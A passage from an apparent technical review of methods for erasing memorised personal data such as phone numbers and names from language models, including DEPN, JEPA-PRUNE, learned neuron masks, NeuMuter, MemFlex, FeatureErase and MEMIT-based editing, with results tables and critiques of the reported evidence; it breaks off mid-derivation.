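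If one neuron varies at a time, the probability and log-probability scores rank the neurons for a given string in the same order. Every score starts from the same unedited probability, so the neuron whose removal leaves the lowest probability ranks first. But the two scores can select different neurons when a developer keeps every neuron above some fraction of the top score. Suppose that zeroing neuron A lowers a string's probability from 0.99 to 0.05, while zeroing neuron B lowers it to 0.88. B's score is 12 per cent of A's when measured by probability, but 4 per cent when measured by log-probability. A 10 per cent cut-off would therefore keep B only if the scores used probability.

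The 2024 paper uses another formula, which adds up the changes in the individual token probabilities. The open-source package *knowledge neurons*, which reimplements the work of Dai and colleagues, averages the scores over tokens for GPT models, which ranks neurons in the same order. Summing or averaging over tokens can change which neuron ranks first. For example, if each digit of a two-digit secret has a probability of 0.9, zeroing neuron C might lower the first digit's probability to 0.1 and leave the second's unchanged, while zeroing neuron D might lower both to 0.4.

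| What the score measures | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the probability of the whole string | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Fall in its log-probability | 2.20 | 1.62 |
| Total fall in the digit probabilities | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Zeroing C makes the complete secret less likely than zeroing D does, because one wrong digit spoils a phone number. Summing the digit probabilities still ranks D first. For secrets that are useful only when complete, the probability or log-probability of the whole string is the better choice.

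### Zeroing the top neurons and voting across texts

For a single private string, DEPN sorts the neurons by score and zeroes the top $z$. It leaves neurons with negative scores alone because they lower the string's probability, and zeroing them would raise it. Zeroing a neuron's activation on every input has the same effect as replacing its output vector with zeros, so a developer can write the edit into the weights, and anyone who downloads the edited model gets it.

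A developer usually has many strings to remove. DEPN scores the neurons separately for each text, counts the texts for which each neuron scores highly, and sets the $z$ neurons with the highest counts to zero. The 2024 paper counts a neuron as high-scoring for a text if its score exceeds 10 per cent of the highest score for that text, and selects neurons that are high-scoring for more than half the texts.

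The best settings have to be found by trial and error. On the project's code page, *DEPN for BERT*, flamewei123 recommends sampling between 20 and 200 private texts, because too few give unrepresentative neurons and too many take too long. flamewei123 also recommends zeroing 10 to 200 neurons for names and phone numbers, and 200 to 500 for ordinary sentences.

Voting favours neurons that many secrets share. For example, four phone numbers might each have their own neuron that scores 0.9 on that number and almost nothing on the others, while a fifth neuron scores 0.2 on all four. Under the 2024 thresholds, the fifth neuron gets four votes and is set to zero, while the four neurons that contribute most get one vote each and are left unchanged.

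Dai and colleagues had used voting for the opposite purpose, taking votes from different wordings of a single fact. They found that two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 of their roughly four knowledge neurons, while facts of different types shared only 0.09. When the votes come from different phone numbers, the neurons with the most votes are more likely to be ones that help produce phone numbers in general.

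One advantage of shared neurons is that an edit can protect numbers the developer never found. In the 2024 experiments, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on company emails, found 93 phone numbers it had memorised, and selected neurons using the 22 most exposed. Average exposure for those 22 fell from 22.36 to 12.47 bits. Based on the averages for the full set, average exposure for the other 71 fell from about 14.2 to 11.7 bits, although a few became more exposed.

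### Results on the Enron emails

For the original experiments, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on the Enron emails, more than 500,000 messages from 158 people at the American energy company. They set aside 5 per cent of the data to measure perplexity. The targets were 20 phone numbers, 20 names and 100 sentences. For the phone numbers, they set 200 neurons to zero, about 0.5 per cent of the total.

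| Model | Exposure of the phone numbers | Perplexity on held-out emails | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without the emails | 1.58 | 25.23 | – |
| Fine-tuned on the emails | 15.74 | 3.07 | 100% |
| The same, with 200 neurons zeroed | 9.78 | 3.11 | 2.4% |
| Trained with differential privacy | 3.12 | 5.43 | 181.4% |

The time column gives each procedure's time relative to ordinary fine-tuning, and the 2.4 per cent covers only finding and editing the neurons. The figure was also under 5 per cent for names and sentences. The edit barely changed how well BERT predicted other emails. Differential privacy protected the numbers much better, but it took far longer and raised perplexity far more.

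Zeroing the neurons removed 5.96 bits of exposure, or 42 per cent of what fine-tuning had added. For seven-digit numbers, this would move the typical rank of the true number from about 180th to about 11,000th out of 10 million. An attacker who can check thousands of guesses would still have a large advantage over someone without the model.

Numbers that appeared often in the emails remained the most exposed. For those that occurred at least ten times, exposure fell from 23.15 to 15.59 bits, which left them about as exposed as the average target was before editing. For rarer numbers, exposure fell from 8.90 to 6.89 bits.

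Editing had a smaller effect on the 100 private sentences, raising their perplexity from 2.30 to 3.67, still far below the 10.05 of BERT trained without the emails.

The results for names are impossible to interpret. The mean reciprocal rank fell from 1.21 to 1.15, but the measure's maximum is 1. Wu and colleagues also say they counted a name as memorised if its score was below 1.5, although a higher score should mean stronger memorisation. That threshold would make sense for an average rank, which would be 1 for a perfectly memorised name. But the scores can't be average ranks either, because BERT without the emails scored 0.87 and no rank can be below 1.

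DEPN worked better on a larger model. On BERT-large, which has 98,304 feed-forward neurons, zeroing 400 of them lowered exposure from 18.10 to 7.63 bits and raised perplexity only from 2.93 to 2.98. On a small four-layer BERT, zeroing 100 neurons lowered exposure from 5.10 to 3.39 bits and raised perplexity from 4.09 to 4.57. The small model had memorised the numbers much less firmly, so there was less to remove.

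The follow-up on GPT-2 compares zeroing with retraining. Retraining the model without the private data took 68 hours and gave the phone numbers an exposure of 3.44 bits. Zeroing neurons with DEPN took half an hour and left exposure at 11.85 bits. Perplexity was also worse after DEPN, at 9.87 compared with 9.03 for the retrained model. DEPN is therefore no substitute for retraining if the aim is a model that behaves as though it had never seen the numbers.

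### How much random deletion achieves

A fall in exposure doesn't show that the right neurons were zeroed, because reciting a phone number requires every digit to be correct and almost any damage might disrupt it. Wu and colleagues tested this by zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They also tried the single-token score from Dai and colleagues.

| How the neurons were chosen | Exposure before | Exposure after | Fall in bits | Perplexity after |
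|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPN's score | 15.54 | 9.78 | 5.76 | 3.11 |
| Single-token score | 15.54 | 10.75 | 4.79 | 3.10 |
| At random | 15.54 | 12.48 | 3.06 | 3.07 |

Random deletion achieved 53 per cent of DEPN's reduction and left perplexity at its original 3.07. With random neurons zeroed, an attacker needs about 8 times as many guesses, and with neurons chosen by DEPN's score, about 54 times as many. The scoring therefore adds a further factor of 6.5, which is a real benefit but much smaller than the headline result suggests.

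The improvement over the single-token score is even smaller, at 0.97 bits, or roughly a factor of two. Wu and colleagues present scoring several tokens together as DEPN's main technical advance. But they used 20 phone numbers and did not report the variation between random draws, so it is hard to tell how much of this improvement would remain if the experiment were repeated.

The random control also has a weakness, because it doesn't match DEPN's choice of layers. Most of DEPN's neurons were in the last three of BERT's 12 layers, while a random choice from the whole model puts only about a quarter there. Zeroing random neurons in those layers might work better than zeroing them throughout the model, in which case part of DEPN's advantage comes from choosing the right layers rather than the right neurons. Shaaban and Elmahallawy avoid this problem by taking as many random neurons from each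 layer as their method selects there.

The concentration in the last layers is a reason for caution. About 40 per cent of the neurons were near the top of the network after one epoch of fine-tuning, or pass through the training data, and about 80 per cent were there after six. Wu and colleagues interpret this increase as privacy neurons gathering together as memorisation deepens. But Eichin and colleagues traced memorised sequences in Pythia mainly to the lower layers. Both findings may be right, since the models differ. Or the lower layers may recognise the context and retrieve the number, while the neurons DEPN finds help turn it into output. Zeroing those neurons would then make the number harder to produce without removing it from the model.

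### More phone numbers and different prompts

DEPN is much less effective on larger batches. Wu and colleagues repeated the phone number experiment with 100 and then 1,000 numbers, zeroing more neurons each time.

| Phone numbers | Neurons zeroed | Exposure before | Exposure after | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 15.74 | 9.78 | 3.11 |
| 100 | 500 | 12.46 | 10.47 | 3.33 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 8.32 | 8.03 | 3.81 |

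With 1,000 numbers, exposure fell by only 0.29 bits, which lengthens an attacker's search by about 22 per cent, while perplexity rose by 24 per cent. The fall in exposure was small partly because the larger batches include numbers the model had memorised less well, as the lower starting values show. But 8.32 bits is far above the 1.44 expected from a model that has not memorised the numbers, so there was plenty left to remove. Voting probably contributes too, because a neuron that matters to only a handful of the 1,000 numbers has almost no chance of being selected.

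In the GPT-2 experiments, zeroing more than 2,500 neurons lowered the average exposure of the 93 memorised numbers from 16.13 to 8.18 bits, but it almost doubled perplexity, from 8.83 to 16.74. Wu and colleagues conclude that DEPN works for a small number of leaks but performs poorly on a large batch.

Rewording the prompt brings back much of the leak, even for a small batch. In another test, all the phone numbers followed the words "Contact me at" in the training data. After editing, Wu and colleagues measured exposure with that prompt and five others.

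| Prompt before the number | Exposure before | Exposure after | Fall in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Contact me at" | 12.52 | 9.77 | 2.75 |
| "Contact me at :" | 11.20 | 9.40 | 1.80 |
| "Contact me:" | 12.50 | 9.68 | 2.82 |
| "Call me at" | 12.31 | 11.82 | 0.49 |
| "My phone number is" | 13.41 | 12.96 | 0.45 |
| "You can call me at" | 13.04 | 12.84 | 0.20 |

DEPN does not seem robust to different prompts, although Wu and colleagues describe it that way because exposure fell for every prompt tested. The edit made an attacker's search 6.7 times as long with the original wording, but only 15 per cent longer with "You can call me at". Before editing, two of the new wordings exposed the numbers even more than the original did, so an attacker would have good reason to try them.

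The edit seems to have weakened the link between "Contact me at" and the numbers while leaving the links from other prompts almost intact. DEPN scores neurons for each number only in the context where the number appeared in training. Scoring them under several wordings, as Dai and colleagues did for facts, might find neurons that these links share.

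## Telling private-data neurons apart from neurons that do other work

A neuron can matter for predicting a name because it stores something about that person, or because the model needs it for any English sentence. DEPN can give both kinds of neuron a high score, so it may select some that the model needs for other text.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy ran into this problem when they adapted DEPN to recent models. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, on Yelp reviews. They then scored its neurons on up to 100 reviews containing names that the model leaked, and applied DEPN's 10 per cent cut-off. Only about 50 of the model's 163,840 neurons qualified, so nearly the same neurons must have ranked highest for every name. Zeroing them multiplied perplexity on unseen reviews by 756. A likely reason is that a few neurons in such models activate very strongly on almost any input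 and so dominate gradient scores whatever the target. DEPN had barely changed BERT's perplexity, so the problem seems to be worse in newer models.

There is some evidence that private-data neurons can be told apart from neurons that do other work. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, found distinct subsets of neurons for memorised and generalised output in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2. Telling them apart requires comparing what a neuron does for the private text with what it does for other text.

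### A reference model that never saw the names

Shaaban and Elmahallawy's method, JEPA-PRUNE, compares the leaking model with one trained on the same records without the personal data. It suits an organisation that has fine-tuned a model on its own records and still has those records.

The organisation trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, on the same frozen base model. The private adapter learns from the original records and is the one the organisation wants to use. The public adapter learns from copies in which a program has replaced each name or number with an invented one of the same shape, such as "Tavomi" for "Parker". It minimises

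$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pub}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(x^{\text{sur}}) + \lambda\,\big[1 - \cos\big(P(h^{\text{sur}}),\, h^{\text{mask}}\big)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary error in predicting the next token of the altered record. In the second term, $h^{\text{sur}}$ is the model's internal vector at the end of that record, $h^{\text{mask}}$ is the vector for the same record with the personal data blanked out, and $P$ is a simple trainable map. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so this term trains the model to represent a record similarly no matter whom it is about. The method is named after this technique, a joint-embedding predictive architecture.

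Next, the organisation looks for leaks. It hides one name in each record and has the private model rank 50 candidate names. A record counts as leaked if the private model ranks the true name first and the base model does not.

For each leaked record $x$, the method makes a version $x^{\text{type}}$ with labels such as "[FIRSTNAME]" in place of the personal data. The public model's vector for this version is the reference, $h^{\text{ref}}$. For any input $z$, the distance between the private model and the reference is

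$$J(z) = 1 - \cos\big(h^{\text{priv}}(z),\, h^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

A neuron's contribution $C(z)$ is how much $J(z)$ falls when the neuron's activation is set to zero. The method estimates $C$ with integrated gradients, once for the original record and once for the labelled version. A neuron that handles grammar or legal vocabulary should contribute about equally to both.

Subtracting one contribution from the other would still favour neurons with large contributions, so the specificity score divides the difference by their total size:

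$$S = \frac{C(x) - C(x^{\text{type}})}{|C(x)| + |C(x^{\text{type}})| + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the median of $|C(x)| + |C(x^{\text{type}})|$ over all neurons. Suppose that it is 0.01 and that two neurons have these contributions:

| Neuron | With the name | With the label | Difference | Specificity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

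Neuron A contributes nearly the same amount with or without the name, yet the difference between its two contributions is larger than B's. B has a much higher specificity score. The $\epsilon$ in the denominator gives low scores to neurons that contribute almost nothing. For example, a neuron with contributions of 0.0004 and 0 scores only 0.04, but would score 1, the maximum, without $\epsilon$.

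For each record, the method keeps neurons that have a positive $C(x)$ and score at least 10 per cent of the record's highest score. If B's score is the highest, the cut-off is 0.05 and A drops out. The method then counts how many records each neuron was kept for, as DEPN does, and zeroes the neurons with the highest counts, up to a fixed limit.

### Results on five models

Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested the method on person names in three sets of 5,000 records: synthetic ai4privacy texts, cases from the European Court of Human Rights (ECHR), and Yelp reviews. The table shows how often an attacker picks the right name out of 50 candidates, compared with 2 per cent for random guessing. JEPA-PRUNE and the random control each zero 1.6 per cent of neurons, while DEPN zeroes however many its rule selects. The last two columns give perplexity on unseen text as a multiple of its value before editing.

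| Data | Model | Unedited | Random | JEPA-PRUNE | Perplexity, JEPA-PRUNE | Perplexity, DEPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai4privacy | Llama-3.2-1B | 12.0% | 6.0% | 4.7% | 1.79 | 1,942 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% | 21.6% | 8.6% | 0.86 | 258 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 17.3% | 9.6% | 5.3% | 1.45 | 144 |
| | Mistral-7B | 49.2% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 0.89 | 145 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 12.3% | 10.3% | 6.0% | 1.15 | 1,474 |
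| ECHR | Llama-3.2-1B | 26.6% | 25.2% | 8.6% | 5.16 | 2,033 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 48.5% | 40.2% | 26.2% | 1.16 | 128 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 42.2% | 35.9% | 24.9% | 1.16 | 114 |
| | Mistral-7B | 59.5% | 53.5% | 33.9% | 0.99 | 26 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.2% | 36.2% | 28.2% | 1.11 | 2,560 |
| Yelp | Llama-3.2-1B | 35.2% | 31.6% | 4.7% | 12.46 | 756 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 55.8% | 49.8% | 43.9% | 1.11 | 28 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 45.8% | 43.5% | 11.0% | 3.09 | 46 |

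JEPA-PRUNE beats random pruning in every row, but it works best on the synthetic data. On real cases and reviews, the attacker still picked the right name for 25 to 44 per cent of records wherever perplexity stayed within 16 per cent of its original value. The attacker's three lowest success rates on real text occurred when perplexity rose to between three and twelve times its original value, so part of the protection probably comes from general damage to the model.

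A second attack sampled 10,240 texts from Gemma-2-2B without a prompt and counted the training names in them. JEPA-PRUNE cut the count from 474 to 59 on ai4privacy and from 126 to 9 on ECHR, while random pruning left 489 and 80. The neurons had been selected with the candidate-ranking attack, so the protection carried over to an attack that was not used to select them.

On ai4privacy, pruning nearly doubled Gemma-2-2B's perplexity on the records it had trained on but improved its predictions of unseen text. One would expect this if the pruned neurons mainly held memorised detail.

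JEPA-PRUNE performed worst on Llama-3.2-1B. On Yelp, zeroing 0.8 per cent of the neurons made perplexity 55 times as high. On ai4privacy, random pruning did at least as well as JEPA-PRUNE. Zeroing a random 3.2 per cent of neurons lowered the attack's success to 3.7 per cent and made perplexity 1.48 times as high, while JEPA-PRUNE, zeroing half as many neurons, lowered success to 4.7 per cent and made perplexity 1.79 times as high. A smaller edit on the same data was a better trade-off, since zeroing 125 neurons lowered success from 12.0 to 7.0 per cent and raised perplexity by less than 1 per cent.

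Pruning for names does little to protect other personal data. In a test on Llama-3.2-1B, the attack success rate went from 33.9 to 33.6 per cent for organisations and from 15.5 to 13.3 per cent for locations. Anyone who also wants to protect addresses would need to find records that leak addresses and run the method on those. The tests assume an attacker who can query the model but cannot access its weights.

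The public model is useful even without the special training term. With 0.8 per cent of Gemma-2-2B's neurons zeroed on ai4privacy, the attack succeeded 31.2 per cent of the time after random pruning, 14.3 per cent with a public model trained on ordinary redacted text, and 9.3 per cent with the full method. Most of the improvement over random pruning therefore came from using a public model at all.

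### Attention neurons and the choice of layers

JEPA-PRUNE also scores attention neurons, which Shaaban and Elmahallawy define as the individual numbers that the attention heads pass to their shared output matrix. This allowed them to test how much a search loses if it covers only feed-forward layers, as DEPN's does. They zeroed the same number of neurons each time, 0.61 per cent of the total, on ai4privacy:

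| Neurons searched | Mistral-7B, attack success | Llama-3.2-1B, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 49.2% | 12.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 11.6% | 5.6% |
| Attention only | 16.9% | 3.0% |
| Both | 9.6% | 5.3% |

Leaving attention out of the search made little difference. On 301 test records, searching only feed-forward neurons and searching both feed-forward and attention neurons differed by six records on Mistral-7B and one on Llama-3.2-1B. Pruning only attention neurons gave the lowest rate on Llama-3.2-1B, but it raised perplexity by 70 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for the other two methods.

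When the search covered both attention and feed-forward neurons, attention neurons made up 51 per cent of those selected on Mistral-7B. Editing either kind alone can block most of the leak, probably because a name has to pass through both to reach the output. Searching only the feed-forward layers may therefore be enough to suppress a name, but this does not show that the model stores the name there.

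Restricting the search to certain layers is riskier. On ai4privacy, 57 per cent of the neurons JEPA-PRUNE selected in Mistral-7B and 74 per cent of those in Llama-3.1-8B were in the first 16 of 32 layers. On ECHR, 78 per cent of Mistral's and 67 per cent of Llama's were in the last 16. DEPN's neurons in BERT were mostly near the top, but searching only there would miss more than half of the neurons JEPA-PRUNE finds on ai4privacy.

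### Learning which neurons to switch off

Gradient scores rate each neuron, and the developer then decides how many to zero. Learning a mask selects the whole set together, so the selection can account for neurons that compensate for one another. A mask value $m$ multiplies each neuron's activation, where 1 leaves the neuron unchanged and 0 switches it off. Training adjusts the mask values and keeps the model's weights frozen.

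Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, alternate between two training steps. One minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{private}}$, which makes the private tokens less likely, and the other minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{general}}$, the usual prediction error on the training text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{private}} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{private}} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{general}} = -\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

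Both steps add a penalty, $\eta R(m)$, that grows with the expected share of neurons switched off. As printed, the sum in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{general}}$ also covers the private tokens, so on those tokens the two steps work against each other. Excluding the private tokens from that sum would avoid this.

Gradient descent cannot train a switch that jumps straight from 0 to 1, because it needs a slope to follow. Chen and colleagues borrow a solution from network pruning, the hard concrete distribution, which makes each mask value random during training:

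$$s = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \log\alpha\Big)\right), \qquad m = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big)$$

At every training step, $\mu$ is a new random number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts $\alpha$. The second formula stretches $s$ to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and cuts off both ends, so $m$ can be exactly 0 or exactly 1. If $\log\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.3$, about a third of draws give 0, a third give 1, and the rest fall in between, where a small change in $\alpha$ changes $m$ and so provides a gradient for training. After training, $\mu$ is dropped and $s$ becomes $\text{sigmoid}(\log\alpha)$. A neuron is then fully off if $\log\alpha$ is below about −2.4 and fully on if it is above about 2.4.

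The group tested this on two sizes of GPT-Neo, measuring how often the model's top prediction was the correct next token:

| Data | Model | Private tokens, before and after | Other text, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | 125M | 31.9% → 18.1% | 59.1% → 50.2% |
| ECHR | 1.3B | 63.3% → 20.0% | 80.0% → 74.7% |
| Enron | 125M | 45.8% → 5.6% | 55.6% → 52.4% |
| Enron | 1.3B | 52.2% → 17.7% | 67.1% → 63.2% |

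The mask is clearly selective, but the paper's claim that it leaves performance unaffected is too strong, since accuracy on other text fell by 3 to 9 percentage points. Accuracy on private tokens came close to zero only when the mask covered about 3.5 per cent of the neurons, and accuracy on other text began to fall once it covered more than 2 per cent. So even a mask trained to spare other text could not suppress private tokens this fully without switching off neurons used for other text. The paper also doesn't compare the mask with random masks of the same size.

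Masks trained on two separate sets of dates overlapped heavily, while masks for different types of information, such as dates and names, overlapped less. This suggests that the masks, like DEPN's voting, pick out neurons that help produce a type of information rather than neurons tied to one person.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, present a version called NeuMuter for developers who have the text to be removed but not the rest of the training data. It targets whole passages instead of marked private tokens. In place of ordinary training text, it uses five altered copies of each passage. BERT makes these by masking one token at a time and filling in its own guess, which keeps the grammar and general subject but loses the particular content. The mask then minimises

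$$\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;+\; \lambda\, \text{KL} \;+\; \eta\, R(m)$$

The first term makes the original passage less likely. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much the mask changes the model's predictions on the altered copies. A neuron needed for grammar affects those copies too, so switching it off is penalized. If BERT knows the passage, as it might with a famous text, it could restore the original words in the copies, and the penalty would then protect the content that the developer wants to remove.

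NeuMuter also scales down the neurons it selects rather than zeroing them all. It selects the feed-forward neurons with the lowest mask values, about 1 per cent of the total, and multiplies each one's activation by its mask value. It returns all other neurons to full strength.

Hou and colleagues used it to remove 32 memorised 200-token passages from GPT-Neo models, continuing until the model predicted them no better than text outside its training data. They also tried gradient ascent, which retrains the whole model to make the passages less likely, and zeroing neurons selected by integrated gradients.

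| Model | NeuMuter | Integrated gradients | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 39.2 | 200.9 | 638.2 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 17.9 | 246.4 | 7.1 million |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 16.5 | 341.2 | 5.2 million |

These are perplexities on general text after removal. The integrated gradients result fits Shaaban and Elmahallawy's finding with DEPN that many neurons with high attribution scores are ones the model needs. With NeuMuter, accuracy on nine standard tests fell by less than half a percentage point on the smallest and largest models.

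The number of neurons a mask selects in a layer is a poor guide to that layer's importance. NeuMuter selected more neurons in the early layers of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but applying the mask to only the first 10 layers reduced memorisation by 2 per cent, while applying it to only the later layers reduced it by 55 per cent. Chen and colleagues found privacy neurons spread almost evenly over the layers and took this as evidence that memorisation is spread evenly too, but showing that would require testing what each layer's neurons do.

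A mask can also cover individual weights instead of whole neurons. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (2024) compared 17 ways of reducing memorisation, including neuron masks and integrated gradients. The best was BalancedSubnet, which learns a mask over individual weights, balancing the removal of memorised text against performance on other data.

### Comparing the gradients for forgetting and keeping

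Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, study a harder problem, where the facts to remove and the facts to keep concern the same person. For example, removing J.K. Rowling's home address from a model should leave information about her books intact. Their test set for private data uses invented writers. A method has to remove information about each writer's parents, email address and home address while keeping the writer's name, genre, place of birth and awards.

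MemFlex selects whole groups of weights, called modules, so it is much coarser than a search for neurons. For each question to forget, it replaces the answer with a random one and calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which training would move the weights to learn the new answer. It averages five such gradients. It does the same for the questions to keep, and compares the two averages in each module.

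MemFlex trains a module only if the cosine between its two gradients is low and the forget gradient is large. In this small example, the cosine must be below 0.5 and the average size of the forget gradient's entries above 1:

| Module | Forget gradient | Retain gradient | Cosine | Average size | Trained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 3.5 | No |
| 2 | (3, 4) | (4, −3) | 0 | 3.5 | Yes |
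| 3 | (0.03, 0.04) | (0.04, −0.03) | 0 | 0.035 | No |

Any change to module 1 that overwrites the private answers would also disturb the answers that should be kept. Module 3 could be changed safely, but it has little influence on the private answers, so module 2 is the one to edit. The paper's formula for the size of the forget gradient contains the retain gradient, which appears to be a misprint.

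On 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and Qwen-1.5 chat models, MemFlex improved on earlier methods' success scores by an average of 7.97 per cent and cut the time per training step by 11.76 per cent. On the private data, the improvement came from preserving more of the knowledge the model should keep. Tian and colleagues describe MemFlex's success at forgetting as only modest, which is a serious weakness if the purpose is to protect someone's address.

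*SIMU* (2025) applies the same principle to smaller units. It first finds the feed-forward neurons that matter most for the forget set, then trains only those. Restricting training in this way does not guarantee that the right weights are changed. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tested current unlearning methods on models where the location of the stored information was known, and found the methods highly imprecise.

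### Editing features instead of neurons

If superposition makes neurons respond to several unrelated things, a better search among neurons can bring only limited improvement. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) use sparse autoencoders to split the model's activity into features, which they expect to be more specific than neurons. In Google's Gemma-2 models, removing the most active feature for a fact lowered the probability of the right answer by about 60 per cent, roughly three times the effect of removing the top neuron.

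Features are not part of the model, so a developer has to turn an edit to a feature into an edit to the weights. The group's method, FeatureErase, does this in three steps:

1. It runs the private text through the model and selects the features whose activation exceeds 30 per cent of the highest.
2. It switches on one selected feature at a time in the autoencoder and decodes it, which shows how strongly each neuron takes part in that feature.
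3. Wherever a neuron's share exceeds 0.1, it sets the corresponding weights in the layer's output matrix to zero.

The paper describes the last step as editing particular weights and leaving the rest of the neuron's output vector intact. Its formulas don't show which weights to edit. They use the feature's number as a row number in the matrix, but the smaller Gemma-2 model has 36,864 features per layer and the matrix has only 2,304 rows. The final formula has no row number and, taken literally, zeroes the neuron's whole output vector.

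To test the method, the group created PrivacyParaRel, a set of 1,500 invented phone numbers, home addresses and email addresses with six wordings of the question for each. They trained Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on these facts and then tried to erase them. The approximate results, which describe both models together, were:

| | FeatureErase | Zeroing neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions the model no longer answers | 80% | 65% |
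| The same, with different wording | 70% | 25% |
| Unrelated questions still answered correctly | 70% | 20% |
| Rise in perplexity | 10% | 30% |

The result for reworded prompts is the most important, because rewording also undid much of DEPN's effect. But the neuron edit is a weak baseline, since it left the model able to answer only a fifth of unrelated questions. FeatureErase itself left about 30 per cent of them without a correct answer, which would be far too much damage for most uses.

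Suppressing a feature may also leave knowledge in place. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that switching off one French feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French but not from understanding it. If private data behaves the same way, a model might stop stating a phone number but still recognise it among several candidates. The finding may not apply to FeatureErase, because the experiment suppressed activations and FeatureErase changes weights.

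### What each method needs

The methods differ in what they need besides the text to be removed.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA-PRUNE | The original records, with personal data marked | A second fine-tuning run |
| Learned privacy mask | Training text with private tokens marked | Training a mask |
| NeuMuter | A model such as BERT to write altered copies | Training a mask |
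| MemFlex | Questions to forget and questions to keep | Fine-tuning part of the model |
| FeatureErase | A sparse autoencoder for each feed-forward layer | Training the autoencoders, unless someone has published them |

NeuMuter is the most practical choice for someone who has downloaded a model and knows only which passages to remove. Removing 32 passages from the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo took under ten minutes on two consumer graphics cards. FeatureErase is practical mainly for models such as Gemma-2, for which Google has published autoencoders for every layer. *PrivacyScalpel* (2025), which also removes privacy features with a sparse autoencoder, first uses probes to find the layers that encode personal data, so a developer could train autoencoders for only those layers. MemFlex requires someone to write out both the facts to remove and the facts to keep, which is worthwhile when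 the two sets are closely related.

JEPA-PRUNE is realistic for an organisation that fine-tuned the model itself. A program can tag the personal data automatically, but any name it misses ends up in the public model's training text. Scoring is slow because a model with 32 layers needs 2,560 forward and backward passes per leaked record (20 steps for two blocks in each layer, on two versions of the record), but a few records may be enough. On Gemma-2-2B, using 10 records lowered the attack's success rate from 40.9 to 12.6 per cent, and using 100 lowered it to 8.6 per cent.

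An organisation that has trained the public adapter could also skip the pruning and use that adapter instead of the private one. On ai4privacy, the public version of Gemma-2-2B revealed none of the training names in the sampling attack, while the pruned private model still revealed 29, even with twice the usual number of neurons zeroed. The public model's overall perplexity was 2.2 times the unedited private model's because it was worse at predicting the personal data. On other tokens, its perplexity was 7 per cent lower than the unedited private model's, and the pruned model's was 18 per cent lower. Pruning is worth the extra leakage only if that difference matters or if the model has to remember some of the real names.

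## Replacing extracted personal data across all feed-forward layers

Private Memorization Editing (PME), by Ruzzetti and colleagues, rewrites feed-forward weights so that a prompt that used to produce a real email address should produce a preset replacement, mail@domain.com. Zeroing a neuron, by contrast, removes its contribution without specifying what the model should output instead.

PME does not select neurons. It gives each feed-forward layer a weight and changes the layer's whole output matrix. The procedure has five steps:

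1. Prompt the model with the 200 tokens that preceded each personal detail in the training data, and keep the prompts that make it output the real detail.
2. Choose a harmless dummy of the same type, such as mail@domain.com for email addresses or phone_number for phone numbers.
3. For each prompt, find a final hidden state that makes the dummy as likely as possible.
4. Estimate how much each layer contributes to the original final state, and assign it the same fraction of the new one.
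5. Change each layer's output matrix so that the layer produces its fraction when it receives this prompt.

The third step uses gradient descent to search for a vector $\delta$ such that $x^* = x + \delta$ gives the dummy a high probability, where $x$ is the final state after the last token of the prompt. This takes little computation because the search only has to apply the unembedding matrix and the softmax, which come after this state. Ruzzetti and colleagues describe the method for a detail that is one token long, but an email address usually takes several.

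### Rewriting a layer as a least-squares memory

The formula for the last step comes from MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues developed in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) to change thousands of facts at once. MEMIT is still a standard method; for example, *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent the family of methods that locate a fact and then edit it.

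MEMIT treats a layer's output matrix $W_0$, whose columns are the neurons' output vectors, as a memory that maps keys to values. A key $k$ is the list of all the layer's activations on one input, and its value is the layer's output, $W_0 k$. Geva and colleagues use "key" differently, giving each neuron its own.

Suppose that training stored the keys in the columns of a matrix $K_0$ with the values in the columns of $M_0$, and that $W_0$ minimises the total squared error $\sum \lVert Wk - m \rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

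$$W_0 C_0 = M_0 K_0^T, \qquad C_0 = K_0 K_0^T$$

The developer now wants new values $M_1$ for the keys $K_1$ that the private prompts produce. The edited matrix $W_0 + \Delta$ should minimise the squared error over the old and new pairs together, so

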